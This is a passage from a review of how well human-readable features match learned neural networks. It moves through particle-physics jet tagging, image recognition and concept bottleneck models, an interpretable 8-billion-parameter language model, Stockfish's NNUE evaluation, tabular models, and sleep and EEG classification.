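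At the finer resolution, the reported differences are between two and five standard deviations. Part of the increase in significance comes from steadier training, since the AUC gap for top tagging grew only slightly. The finer resolution improved both models by more than the gap between them, and the readable model at 0.025 beat the transformer at 0.1. The gap grew most when the models had to distinguish Pythia's top jets from Herwig's, from 0.016 to 0.031.

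Furuichi and colleagues explain how fine detail can help the transformer in particular. Tracks and the electromagnetic calorimeter, which measures electrons and photons, locate particles more precisely than the hadronic calorimeter does. A very tight cluster therefore indicates which part of the detector recorded it, which gives some information about the types of particle involved. The transformer can infer this from the positions alone, but none of the listed observables was designed to capture it.

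### Ten kinds of jet

*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (Neeraj and Sarkar, 2026) reports the largest gap. It uses JetClass, a public set of simulated jets in ten equally common classes. One class contains ordinary jets from quarks and gluons, five contain Higgs boson decays to different combinations of particles, and the other four contain decays of top quarks and of W and Z bosons.

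Their list had 108 observables. Of these, 101 were EFPs, and the other seven were the jet mass, the mass after removal of soft radiation, the jet width, two ratios of N-subjettiness values, the particle count, and a measure of how unevenly the particles share the momentum. They trained three models on the list and compared them with a published Particle Transformer that receives only the particles' energies, momenta and directions:

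| Model | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.100 | 0% |
| Logistic regression on 108 observables | 0.537 | 68% |
| Boosted trees on 108 observables | 0.578 | 74% |
| Neural network on 108 observables | 0.600 | 77% |
| Particle Transformer | 0.746 | 100% |

The completeness figures treat the transformer as the best achievable model. For the best readable model, the calculation is

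$$\frac{0.600 - 0.100}{0.746 - 0.100} \approx 0.77.$$

The readable observables achieve about three quarters of the transformer's improvement over guessing, but they misclassify 40% of jets, compared with 25% for the transformer. Replacing logistic regression with a neural network raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, less than half the 14.6-point gap that remained.

Neeraj and Sarkar call the 0.146 an upper estimate of what the transformer uses beyond these observables. They trained the readable models on 200,000 jets, and the last doubling, from 100,000, still raised the neural network's accuracy by 0.007. JetClass has about 100 million training jets, roughly nine more doublings. If each added another 0.007, the total gain would be about 0.06, less than half of the gap, and such gains usually shrink as the sample grows. The shortage of data therefore probably explains some of the gap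 but not most of it.

Three of the ten classes account for half of the accuracy gap between the readable network and the transformer. The readable network identified 30 percentage points fewer of the Higgs bosons that decay to bottom quarks, 22 points fewer of those that decay to charm quarks, and 21 points fewer of the top quarks whose decay produces an electron or muon. These shortfalls total 73 points, and the shortfalls over all ten classes must total 146 because the classes are equally common.

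These classes differ in the type of particle involved. A Higgs boson produces two prongs whether it decays to bottom or charm quarks, and energies and angles do little to distinguish the two cases. None of the 108 observables indicates whether a jet contains a muon. The transformer receives no particle types either, but each particle's mass can be calculated from its simulated energy and momentum, and the mass partly reveals its type.

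A version of the transformer that also receives each particle's type and the distance of its track from the collision point reaches an accuracy of about 0.86. That is 0.11 higher than the simpler transformer, a gain nearly as large as the gap between the simpler transformer and the readable model. Physicists could easily define readable observables from the same information, such as the number of muons or displaced tracks. Neeraj and Sarkar's comparison doesn't include them, so it shows the limits of one standard list of observables more than the limits of readable features in general.

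### Why the gap varies

The results vary partly because researchers report accuracy in different ways. The table makes the comparisons consistent, using AUC in place of accuracy for two-class tasks. For those tasks, "mistakes" means background jets accepted at the same signal efficiency.

| Comparison | Classes | Completeness | Mistakes relative to the best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furuichi and colleagues, Pythia, coarse resolution | 2 | 99% | 1.1 times |
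| 2019 comparison, N-subjettiness network | 2 | 99% | 1.5 times |
| Lu and colleagues, 31 observables | 7 | 97% | 1.2 times |
| Lu and colleagues, 136 observables | 7 | 94% | 1.5 times |
| Neeraj and Sarkar, 108 observables | 10 | 77% | 1.6 times |

Readable observables look far worse on the ten-class task than in the 2019 comparison when measured by completeness, but almost the same when measured by the number of mistakes. Top jets and ordinary jets are so easy to separate that nearly any sensible tagger achieves most of the possible improvement, and the networks do better only on the few difficult jets that remain.

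The accuracy gap tends to widen with more classes, because the list of observables must separate every pair. But the kind of class matters more than the number. Lu and colleagues' seven classes differ mostly in their number of prongs, which N-subjettiness was designed to measure, and a short list of observables did well. JetClass includes pairs of classes that differ mainly in the type of quark, which the standard observables do little to distinguish.

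Resolution matters because a jet contains information at many scales, from the directions of its main prongs down to single soft particles. Larkoski (2025), in *A Step Toward Interpretability*, proposes a way to find out which scales a task depends on. The method starts from a distance between jets, measured in GeV, which is small when two jets spread their energy over similar angles. It then blurs the likelihood ratio by counting all the jets within a distance $\epsilon$ of the jet $x$:

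$$\mathcal{L}(x|\epsilon) = \frac{\int dx'\,p_{\mathrm{quark}}(x')\,\Theta\big(\epsilon - d(x,x')\big)}{\int dx'\,p_{\mathrm{gluon}}(x')\,\Theta\big(\epsilon - d(x,x')\big)}.$$

Here $d(x,x')$ is the distance between two jets, and $\Theta$ is 1 for jets closer than $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. If 300 quark jets and 100 gluon jets from equally large samples lie within $\epsilon$ of some jet, its blurred ratio is 3. A small $\epsilon$ keeps fine differences between jets, and a large one averages over them. If the ratio suddenly separates the classes much better as $\epsilon$ shrinks past some value, that value marks an important scale.

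Larkoski applied this to 20,000 quark jets and 20,000 gluon jets and compared five values of $\epsilon$, from 30 down to 10 GeV. The separation improved smoothly as $\epsilon$ decreased, so no single scale was especially important. A list that describes only the coarse structure of these jets should therefore fall further behind as the resolution improves.

The list can still be short, because one readable number can summarise a lot of fine detail if physicists know which one to compute. The particle count, for example, responds to emissions at every scale, and in a standard approximation it ranks quark and gluon jets exactly as the likelihood ratio does.

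Larkoski's method also shows how slowly more data reveals fine detail. In a sample of $n$ jets, the average distance from a jet to the nearest jet of the other class was about $19.4\,n^{-0.12}$ GeV. Halving that distance takes roughly 320 times as many jets. Reaching 1 GeV, where single soft particles begin to matter, would take more than 10 billion jets, far more than any current training set contains. Every network must therefore fill in large gaps between its training examples, and Larkoski suggests that giving it the particle count directly may help. For jets of a fixed mass, such as those from W bosons, theory predicts that the distance shrinks faster, roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as many jets would halve it.

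The most accurate tagger can depend on the size of the training set. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes earlier work by Batson and Kahn, who found that the errors of top taggers fall at different rates as the training set grows. The same paper warns that a tagger may appear to have reached the limit set by physics when more data would still improve it. Results such as Furuichi and colleagues' near tie, on a few hundred thousand jets per class, may therefore not hold for transformers trained on many millions.

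### How close the networks are to the limit

All these comparisons measure readable observables against a network. If the network falls short of the limit set by the likelihood ratio, readable observables could match it and still miss much of the information in a jet.

Nobody can compute that ratio for real jets, so Geuskens and colleagues used synthetic ones. They trained a generative model, a network that produces new examples resembling its training data, on 10 million top jets and 10 million ordinary ones. The model divides the possible momenta and directions into bins and generates a jet one particle at a time, from the highest transverse momentum to the lowest, much as a language model generates text word by word. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive particles gives the exact probability of the whole jet. Geuskens and colleagues could therefore compute the likelihood ratio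 for every synthetic jet and compare it with taggers trained on the same jets.

When the taggers kept half of the top jets, their background rejection was at most about 550, far below the likelihood ratio's value of about 3,300. Geuskens and colleagues tested one tagger on jets cut down to their first few particles. It reached the optimum for jets with one or two particles but began to fall behind once they had more than five. They concluded that current taggers do not capture the full complexity of jets.

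Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025), in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, suggested another possible explanation. The generative model might exaggerate the differences between top jets and ordinary jets. The likelihood ratio would then reflect artificial differences that no tagger could find in the original jets.

They built an improved model of the same type and found an even larger gap. They then trained a different kind of generative model, EPiC-FM, which handles continuous momenta without bins and also provides probabilities. For its jets, the likelihood ratio rejected less than twice as much background as a leading tagger. Taggers therefore appeared far from the limit under the first type of model but close to it under the second.

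To decide between them, Pang and colleagues trained the language-style model on jets from EPiC-FM, whose true likelihood ratio they could compute. If the language-style model reproduced these jets accurately, its own likelihood ratio would show about the same separation. That ratio showed far more, so the model must have created the excess.

Very small errors can have this effect when two classes are already well separated. Pang and colleagues give an example with two bell-shaped distributions in ten dimensions, whose centres differ by 1 in each dimension. Moving each centre outwards by 0.1 changes the distributions so little that the best classifier can hardly tell the old from the new (AUC about 0.6), but it raises the best possible background rejection at 50% signal efficiency from about 1,300 to about 13,500. Geuskens and colleagues had checked that a classifier could not easily distinguish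 their synthetic jets from the binned originals, but the example shows that a model can pass such a check and still exaggerate the limit tenfold.

Pang and colleagues suspect that the language-style model partly memorised its training jets. It fitted those jets better than new ones, by a growing margin, and models trained on fewer jets exaggerated the separation much more. EPiC-FM did not show this pattern.

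But EPiC-FM doesn't copy the JetClass jets perfectly either. A classifier could tell the two apart with an AUC of 0.67 for ordinary jets and 0.77 for top jets, so EPiC-FM may have blurred real differences between the classes. Pang and colleagues also used only the 40 particles with the highest transverse momentum in each jet and left out particle types. Their test is strong evidence that the language-style model exaggerates the gap, but weaker evidence that taggers are close to the true limit.

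In a short note, *The fundamental limit of jet tagging: Beyond top jets*, Koller and Reyes-González (July 2026) applied the language-style approach to jets from W bosons, Z bosons, and Higgs bosons that decay to gluons. The large gap for top jets remained, but the gap was much smaller for the other three and nearly disappeared in some cases. They suggest that top jets have a richer structure, which leaves more for taggers to learn. Pang and colleagues' argument would lead to the same pattern for a different reason. Top jets are the easiest to separate, so small errors in the model would exaggerate their limit the most. Koller and Reyes-González saw no sign of conventional overfitting in the training records they show. They accept that the estimated limit depends on the generative model, and they present their results as a comparison between kinds of jet, not as a definite value for the limit.

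More data may not settle the matter soon. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) found the effect of dataset size on jet generators far too unclear for physicists to predict how the generators improve. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) estimates a limit without generators, by extrapolating from the errors of taggers of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. That limit changes when the taggers receive different input features or more particles per jet, so it applies only to a given choice of input.

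For readable observables, the dispute matters most for top jets. If Geuskens and colleagues are right, a list of observables that matches today's best tagger still lets through about six times as much background as necessary. Koller and Reyes-González's results suggest that there is much less room for improvement for W bosons. This makes it more likely that the seven observables that matched an image network on that task had captured most of the available information, although the study of those observables used different simulated jets and a less advanced network.

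Theorists have also begun to calculate the limit directly. Larkoski (2024), in *Systematic Interpretability and the Likelihood for Boosted Top Quark Identification*, derived an approximate likelihood ratio for telling top jets from bottom-quark jets. It starts from what any top jet should have: three prongs, one of them from a bottom quark, a total mass that matches the top quark, and a pair of prongs whose mass matches the W boson. Within this approximation, the best possible tagger follows from properties that people can name, and the calculation firmly bounds any tagger's performance. Adding more radiation makes the problem harder, and *More QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning* (2026) predicts that the range of possible jets eventually becomes too large for any compact, easily understood observable to describe.

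## Images, language and chess: where hand-designed features fell behind

Image recognition, language and chess lack a ready-made vocabulary of features like the one physicists have for jets. In all three fields, learned representations have overtaken features that people spent decades designing. These cases are the best evidence that the performance gap depends on the kind of data.

### Image recognition before and after 2012

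Before 2012, the most successful systems for recognising objects began with hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. SIFT, the best known of these, divides a patch into a four-by-four grid. In each cell it adds up how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers that describe the local edges.

A photograph contains many patches, so the systems had to pool them. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes the usual method, called a bag of features. An algorithm groups similar patches from many images into a vocabulary of "visual words". The system then counts how often each visual word occurs in an image and passes the counts to a classifier, often a weighted sum. The counts don't record where the patches were, much as a word count doesn't record the order of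 the words.

These features were hand-designed but only partly readable. A person can follow how the 128 numbers are calculated, but a visual word is a cluster that an algorithm found, and it may not match anything people have a name for.

The ImageNet contest tested such systems on photographs from 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if a system's five best guesses included the right category. In 2012 the winning entry, which averaged several versions of a neural network called AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which combined SIFT with other hand-designed patch descriptions, had an error rate of 26.2%.

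Unlike the older systems, AlexNet learned its own description of each patch and could combine distant parts of the image in complicated ways. The contest result doesn't show which of these differences mattered more.

### Networks that only add up small patches

Brendel and Bethge separated the two with networks called BagNets. They altered ResNet-50, a standard image network, so that each of its final features depends on only a small square of the image. For each square, the network computes 2,048 learned features and uses a weighted sum to turn them into a score for every category. It then averages the scores over all the squares, regardless of their position. This last step is readable because a person can see exactly how much each part of the image contributed to the answer.

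| Model | What each final feature depends on | Right category among five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier bag-of-features systems | Small patches, mostly described by hand | Up to 75% |
| BagNet | 17 by 17 pixels | About 80.5% |
| Single AlexNet | Large parts of the image | About 80.5% |
| BagNet | 33 by 33 pixels | 87.6% |
| VGG-16, a deeper network | Large parts of the image | 90.1% |

The images were 224 pixels wide, so even the larger squares cover only about 2% of the picture. The better BagNet makes about half as many errors as the older systems, though it combines its patches just as simply. Most of the older systems' shortfall in accuracy therefore came from how they described each patch. This is strong evidence for learned features, and it shows that a readable rule can lose little accuracy when the features are good.

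People can often say what the learned features respond to. BagNets recognised book jackets mainly by the lettering on the cover, so they confused them with T-shirts and websites with text. They recognised flamingos by their beaks and mixed them up with storks. But nobody can write down a rule that computes the 2,048 numbers, so descriptions like these can't replace them.

Ordinary networks may work somewhat like BagNets. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images so that the textures survived but the overall shapes did not, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled images very hard to recognize. They also covered several patches of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, the effect of covering them all was roughly the sum of their separate effects, as it is in a BagNet.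 Distant parts of the image interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks, so those networks are less like BagNets.

### Concept bottleneck models

BagNets have a readable rule and learned features. Concept bottleneck models are an attempt to make the features readable too. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)),$$

where $x$ is a photograph, $g$ is a network that predicts a list of named concepts such as "black wings", and $f$ predicts the answer from that list alone. People choose the concepts and label examples of them, but training determines how $g$ detects them. The names are readable, although the calculation behind each score is not.

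Koh and colleagues tested the idea on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape as the concepts. They trained the two parts in three ways and compared the results with a standard network:

| Training | Error rate on bird species |
|---|---|
| $f$ learns from the true attributes | 24.0% |
| $f$ learns from the attributes that $g$ predicts | 24.3% |
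| $f$ and $g$ train together | 19.9% |
| Standard network without concepts | 17.5% |

The best concept model made 14% more errors than the standard network, and the other two made nearly 40% more. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the concept models did slightly better than the standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 grades against 0.441. Radiologists assign these grades by looking at bone spurs, narrowed joints and other signs, and Koh and colleagues used ten of those signs as concepts. Because the signs largely define the grade, the list could leave out little that mattered, whereas no such list defines a bird species.

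The bird results also make the attributes look more informative than they are. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers only the attributes that a person had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with about 80% for the best concept model of Koh and colleagues. Each photograph's labels came from a single worker and included some mistakes, so perfect labels might support a higher score.

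This is partly because Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes. A network can then predict the attributes by recognising the species first, even if the wings or the beak are out of view. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by restricting a network to small patches of the image, as in a BagNet. The accuracy of a classifier using the network's concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Much of the concept models' accuracy therefore comes from species information that leaks into the scores, and the gap of 2.4 percentage points understates what a model would lose if it used only the attributes.

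### Named concepts on ImageNet

Many newer concept models start from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns both images and text into lists of numbers, and an image's list tends to be close to that of a matching description. These concept models are usually compared with a linear probe, a weighted sum trained directly on CLIP's numbers for the image, without being restricted to human-readable concepts.

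In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) built such a model by first using a sparse autoencoder to find recurring patterns in CLIP's image representations. Language models then named each pattern from the pictures that activated it most and discarded names for things that were not visible or relevant. The method approximates each new image's CLIP representation with a weighted sum of the CLIP representations of a few concept names. It throws away whatever this sum doesn't capture, and a final linear layer predicts the category.

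| Task | Linear probe | Named concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.90% | 84.48% |
| Bird species | 84.54% | 84.80% |
| Aircraft models | 64.03% | 62.95% |
| Satellite images | 94.98% | 93.31% |
| Skin tumours | 83.18% | 81.39% |
| Average of 11 tasks | 87.38% | 86.97% |

The accuracy gap has disappeared on ImageNet and is less than half a point on average. Three rival concept models scored between 82.98% and 84.15% on ImageNet, so the result is not unique to one method. The losses are largest on specialised images, where general-purpose concept names may omit important details.

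Both columns depend on CLIP, however. The table shows that named directions can replace CLIP's raw numbers in the last step, but a person with only the list of names could not compute the scores. The linear probe also leaves CLIP unchanged, so a network trained further on each task might do better than either.

High accuracy doesn't even show that the names matter. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts in one common type of model with strings of random letters, and then with terms from Roman law. The models were still more than 85% accurate on a 100-category version of ImageNet. In this type, one weighted sum turns the image's numbers $z$ into concept scores and another turns the scores into an answer:

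$$W_f\,(W_c\,z) = (W_f W_c)\,z.$$

The two steps are equivalent to a single weighted sum of the original numbers. With enough concepts, that sum can be almost anything, so the model is a linear probe with concept labels attached. Tapli and colleagues prevent this by adding a nonlinear step. Gong and colleagues' method isn't purely linear either, because it picks a few concepts for each image. But its final layer also works on an approximate copy of CLIP's numbers, so its accuracy is weak evidence that each score means what its name suggests. Forcing every concept to be a yes or no leaves less room for hidden information, but *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found that this often lowers accuracy.

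Adding concepts improves accuracy most when a model has few of them. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a model that finds its own concepts and matches an unrestricted network on six sets of images. On three of the smaller sets, including a ten-category subset of ImageNet, 27 or fewer concepts were enough to reach 90% of the model's full accuracy, and a few more raised that to 98%.

Like completeness, these percentages can be high even when there are many errors. If the full accuracy is 95%, reaching only 90% of it raises the error rate from 5% to 14.5%, and reaching 98% of it raises the error rate to 6.9%.

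### Language models built on named concepts

Individual words are readable features, but a text can be persuasive, sarcastic or about investing without containing any particular word. Early concept models for text used GPT-4 to label each text with concepts, then trained a weighted sum on the labels. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), this required so many queries that one such system was practical only for about 250 texts. The paper instead builds a layer of concepts into the language model, which can then generate text as well as classify it.

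The largest test so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. In its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company says the model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

Before a language model picks a word, it has computed a list of numbers $h$ that summarises the context. Steerling-8B splits this list into three parts:

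$$h = k + u + \varepsilon.$$

The part $k$ is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 named concepts, such as "Risk and Danger". A separate model labelled passages of the training text with these concepts. The part $u$ is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed concepts, learned without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains. The score of each possible word is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept added to it.

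*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares Steerling-8B with ordinary open models of similar size. The table shows its scores, in per cent, on choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag), exam questions (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), and its average over seven tests:

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
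| LLaMA2 7B | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 on average mainly because it is much better at mathematics, which its developers emphasised late in training. It is about ten points behind LLaDA, which also generates text by filling in masked words. But all of these competitors used at least twice as much training computation and learned from different data, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the concepts.

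Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training smaller models on the same data with and without concepts. Error fell slightly faster with added computation in the concept models, so the penalty for using concepts showed no sign of growing. Some of this faster improvement is artificial, because the concept library takes up most of the parameters in the smallest models and makes them less accurate. It accounts for 89% of the parameters in a ten-million-parameter model, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. The largest of these training runs also used about 250 times less computation than Steerling-8B.

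The residual $\varepsilon$ makes a small penalty less surprising. It is defined as $h - k - u$, so $k$, $u$ and $\varepsilon$ always add up to the original $h$, and the model can use everything an ordinary one could. Training only discourages the model from relying on $\varepsilon$, by randomly leaving it out. Named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the size of the contributions to a word's score, but this figure doesn't measure how much the named ones could do alone.

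One experiment removed the residual in models of about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the models lost nearly half of their improvement over guessing. They could still use the unnamed concepts, and a model restricted to the named ones would have even less to work with. The drop in accuracy might be smaller in a larger model, but Madsen and colleagues considered it serious enough to keep the residual in Steerling-8B.

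### Stockfish before and after its neural network

Chess offers a cleaner comparison because programmers can replace one part of a program and leave the rest alone. Stockfish, a leading free program, searches through possible continuations, as AlphaZero does, and scores the positions it reaches. For years, it calculated the score with a formula that experts had written by hand, based on features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. Developers tested and tuned the formula over many thousands of games.

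In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which computes a position's score from basic inputs such as where the pieces stand. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network learned from millions of positions that a moderate-depth search had already scored. A chess move changes only a few of the inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation instead of starting again.

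The developers played the two versions against each other with the same search. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. Counting a draw as half a point, it scored 63%. Chess players express such results as a difference $D$ in Elo rating, defined by

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

A score of 63% corresponds to a difference of about 93 Elo points. In another 40,000 games, with more time and eight processor threads, the difference was 89 points. The margin of error was about two points in both tests.

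The network won even though it is slower. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined about half as many positions per second. The more accurate evaluation of each position therefore made up for a much smaller search.

The hand-written formula remained useful for a while. *Stockfish NNUE* describes a change later that month, after which the program used the network only for positions where the two sides had roughly equal material and the formula for the rest. This gained another 20 Elo points because the formula was faster and lopsided positions need less careful judgement. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the first official release with the network was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor, although that figure includes other improvements.

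The developers deleted the hand-written formula in August 2023. By then it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, so the network would be expected to score about 81% against it. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the formula, uses a second, smaller network to quickly score easily decided positions, the last job that had suited the formula.

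The 2020 tests are better evidence than the later figure of 250 points, because developers kept improving the networks in between. The tests show that the network judged positions better, but they don't show why. Both versions had the complete position to work from, so the old formula didn't lack raw information. It might have lacked important features, or it might have combined good ones badly. People may be able to learn some of the missing ideas, since grandmasters learned a few of AlphaZero's from examples. Giving the formula's hand-written terms to a network would distinguish between the two explanations, as the same test did for the six standard observables of W bosons.

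## Tables, medical recordings and human choices: where the gap is small

Stockfish's hand-written formula lost to a network, although both had the complete chess position. In some other fields, quantities defined by people achieve most or all of a network's accuracy. Usually people had already identified much of the useful information, by choosing the columns of a table or by learning over decades which parts of a signal matter.

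### A sum of curves

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a readable model for tables that is much more flexible than a weighted sum. Spielman and Zwolak (2026), in *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, write its score as

$$F(x) = b + \sum_{k} c_k(x_k) + \sum_{\text{pairs } (k,m)} s_{km}(x_k, x_m).$$

Here $b$ is a starting value, each $c_k$ is a curve that depends on one column, and each $s_{km}$ is a surface that depends on two columns. The last sum covers only a few pairs, so a person can plot and inspect every term.

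Suppose a hospital uses an EBM to predict whether a patient will return within a month. The starting value is −2.0, the curve for age adds 0.8 for this patient, the curve for blood pressure subtracts 0.3, and the surface for age and blood pressure together adds 0.5. The total is $F = -1.0$, which the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-F})$ turns into a probability of 27%. A doctor who doubts the prediction can see how much each term contributed to it.

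Training builds the curves by boosting. At each step, the algorithm fits a small decision tree to the errors in the current scores and adds the tree's output to those scores. Ordinary boosted trees can combine any columns, so after thousands of steps nobody can say what a single column does. In an EBM, each tree may use only one column or one of the chosen pairs, and its correction goes into the matching curve or surface. As a result, the model can't express a pattern that depends on three columns at once, such as a drug that is dangerous only for older patients with weak kidneys.

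### How much accuracy the curves cost

For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier comparisons and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks on tables. They trained 16 kinds of model on these and rated the results with Elo, the chess rating scale, setting an untuned random forest at 1,000. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives ratings for 99 entries on the same datasets. Unless marked otherwise, the scores below are for tuned models that average several versions.

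| Model | Elo, 2025 | Elo, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 919 | 988 |
| Random forest, untuned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| EBM | 1,292 | 1,254 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 1,411 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,569 | 1,476 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained network), untuned | not included | 1,859 |
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network), untuned | not included | 1,957 |

Elo ratings depend on which models take part, so only differences within a column are meaningful. In 2025 the EBM was 240 points behind LightGBM, which corresponds to the EBM winning on about one dataset in five. Without tuning, the two were nearly level, with the EBM at 1,202 and LightGBM at 1,206. Tuning and averaging added 326 points to LightGBM but only 90 to the EBM, perhaps because the EBM is a sum of curves and has less to tune.

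Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much. Erickson and colleagues therefore also measured how much each model's error would fall if a user switched to the best method for each dataset. The average was 14.4% for the EBM, 8.3% for LightGBM and 30.6% for the linear model, which implies, very roughly, that the EBM's error was 7% higher than LightGBM's. Replacing a linear model's straight lines with curves and adding interactions between a few pairs of features thus recovers most of the accuracy it loses.

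The gap on tables was small partly because neural networks for tables were not yet very good, and pretrained networks have since widened it. Such a network is first trained on a huge number of other tables, most of them artificial. It then takes a user's labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without further training. Going by the 2026 ratings, the EBM would beat Kumo-Tabular on fewer than one dataset in fifty. Switching to the best method would cut the EBM's error by 20.6% and Kumo-Tabular's by 4.4%, so the EBM's error is about a fifth higher than Kumo-Tabular's.

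Both kinds of model receive the same columns, so the gap comes from how the models combine those columns and from what the networks learned beforehand. Rudin's argument that simple rules are enough when the columns are meaningful still describes the older comparison fairly well, but it is harder to defend against pretrained networks. *Beyond IID* (2026), which tested more varied tables, reports that openly available pretrained models did well with up to 100,000 training rows but lost to tuned traditional methods on larger tables and on tables whose rows came in groups, such as several visits by one patient. Erickson and colleagues add that they used each table as it stood, and that new columns designed by people could improve the scores and change the ranking.

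### Sleep stages

Medical recordings are raw signals, so someone has to design features to extract from them first. To diagnose sleep disorders, technicians record brain waves, eye movements and muscle tension overnight. An expert then assigns each 30-second stretch to one of five stages, which can take two hours for each night of recording. Researchers have mostly tried to automate this task with increasingly complex deep networks.

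Van Der Donckt, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2022) returned to hand-designed features in *Do Not Sleep on Traditional Machine Learning*. They took 131 quantities from existing software, such as the strength of slow waves, the ratio of slow to fast waves, and how often the signal crosses zero. They computed each quantity over eight overlapping or neighbouring stretches of the recording, so that each 30 seconds came with its context, and gave the resulting 1,048 numbers to logistic regression and to boosted trees.

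On recordings from 20 people, logistic regression had a macro F1 score of 0.809, the same as the best network trained on those recordings alone. (F1 combines the share of a stage's labels that are correct with the share of its true cases that the model finds, and macro F1 averages this over the stages.) Logistic regression only uses a weighted sum of the features, so the features must have contained nearly all the information that this network could use. On another set of recordings, from 62 people, the boosted trees scored 0.817 and the best network 0.847.

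The comparison with one small network, TinySleepNet, shows how the result varies with the data:

| Recordings | People | 30-second stretches | Accuracy, boosted trees | Accuracy, TinySleepNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-EDF, first 20 people | 20 | 42,230 | 86.4% | 85.4% |
| Sleep-EDF, all people | 78 | 195,168 | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| MASS | 62 | 59,317 | 86.7% | 87.5% |

The trees' lead disappears when the Sleep-EDF sample grows, which fits Van Der Donckt and colleagues' view that deep networks need more data. But the amount of data is only part of the explanation, because the larger sample includes much older people, and the network does best on MASS, which has fewer than a third as many stretches. TinySleepNet also used only brain signals, while the trees used eye and muscle signals too.

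Small differences in accuracy are hard to interpret because human experts disagree. Two experts scoring the same night agree on about 83% of stretches, and one expert who scores it twice agrees with their first scoring on about 90%. Van Der Donckt and colleagues therefore question whether an extra point of accuracy matters much.

### Abnormal brain recordings

A related task is to decide whether a recording of brain waves, an electroencephalogram (EEG), is normal or shows signs of a disorder such as epilepsy or stroke. Gemein, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostics of EEG Pathology*, used 2,993 recordings from Temple University Hospital, 276 of them for testing. The only earlier attempt with hand-designed features on these data was 78.8% accurate, while networks had reached 85% or more. Researchers had taken the 78.8% as the baseline for hand-designed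 features in general.

Gemein and colleagues computed 8,631 features for each recording, including the strength of waves in different frequency bands and how closely the signals from pairs of electrodes were synchronized. A random forest using these features was 84.06% accurate. A second approach used only 231 features, which describe how strongly each electrode's signal varies and how it varies with the others, and reached 85.87% with a classifier suited to them. The best of their four neural networks reached 86.16%, which is less than one test recording better than the second approach. Most of the gap between the random forest and the best network had therefore come from a poor choice of features.

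Both approaches also relied on similar information, mainly slow waves near the temples. But the classifier that reached 85.87% was not fully readable, even though its inputs were. It compares each new recording with many training examples in a way that nobody could follow by hand.

The near tie is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemein and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two models, but they used a very cautious test. Two models typically agreed on about 250 of the 276 recordings, and the test counted half of these agreements as wins for each model. Even if two models disagreed on 20 recordings and the same one was right every time, the difference would not be significant.

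The gap was larger when Gemein and colleagues cross-validated the models, testing them on parts of the 2,717 other recordings. The electrode approach was only about 81% accurate, while the networks scored within 0.6 points of their final results, so the best network was roughly five points ahead. They suggest that the electrode approach may have fitted the data too loosely in cross-validation. The random forest's result is more reliable, and it leaves a gap of about two points.

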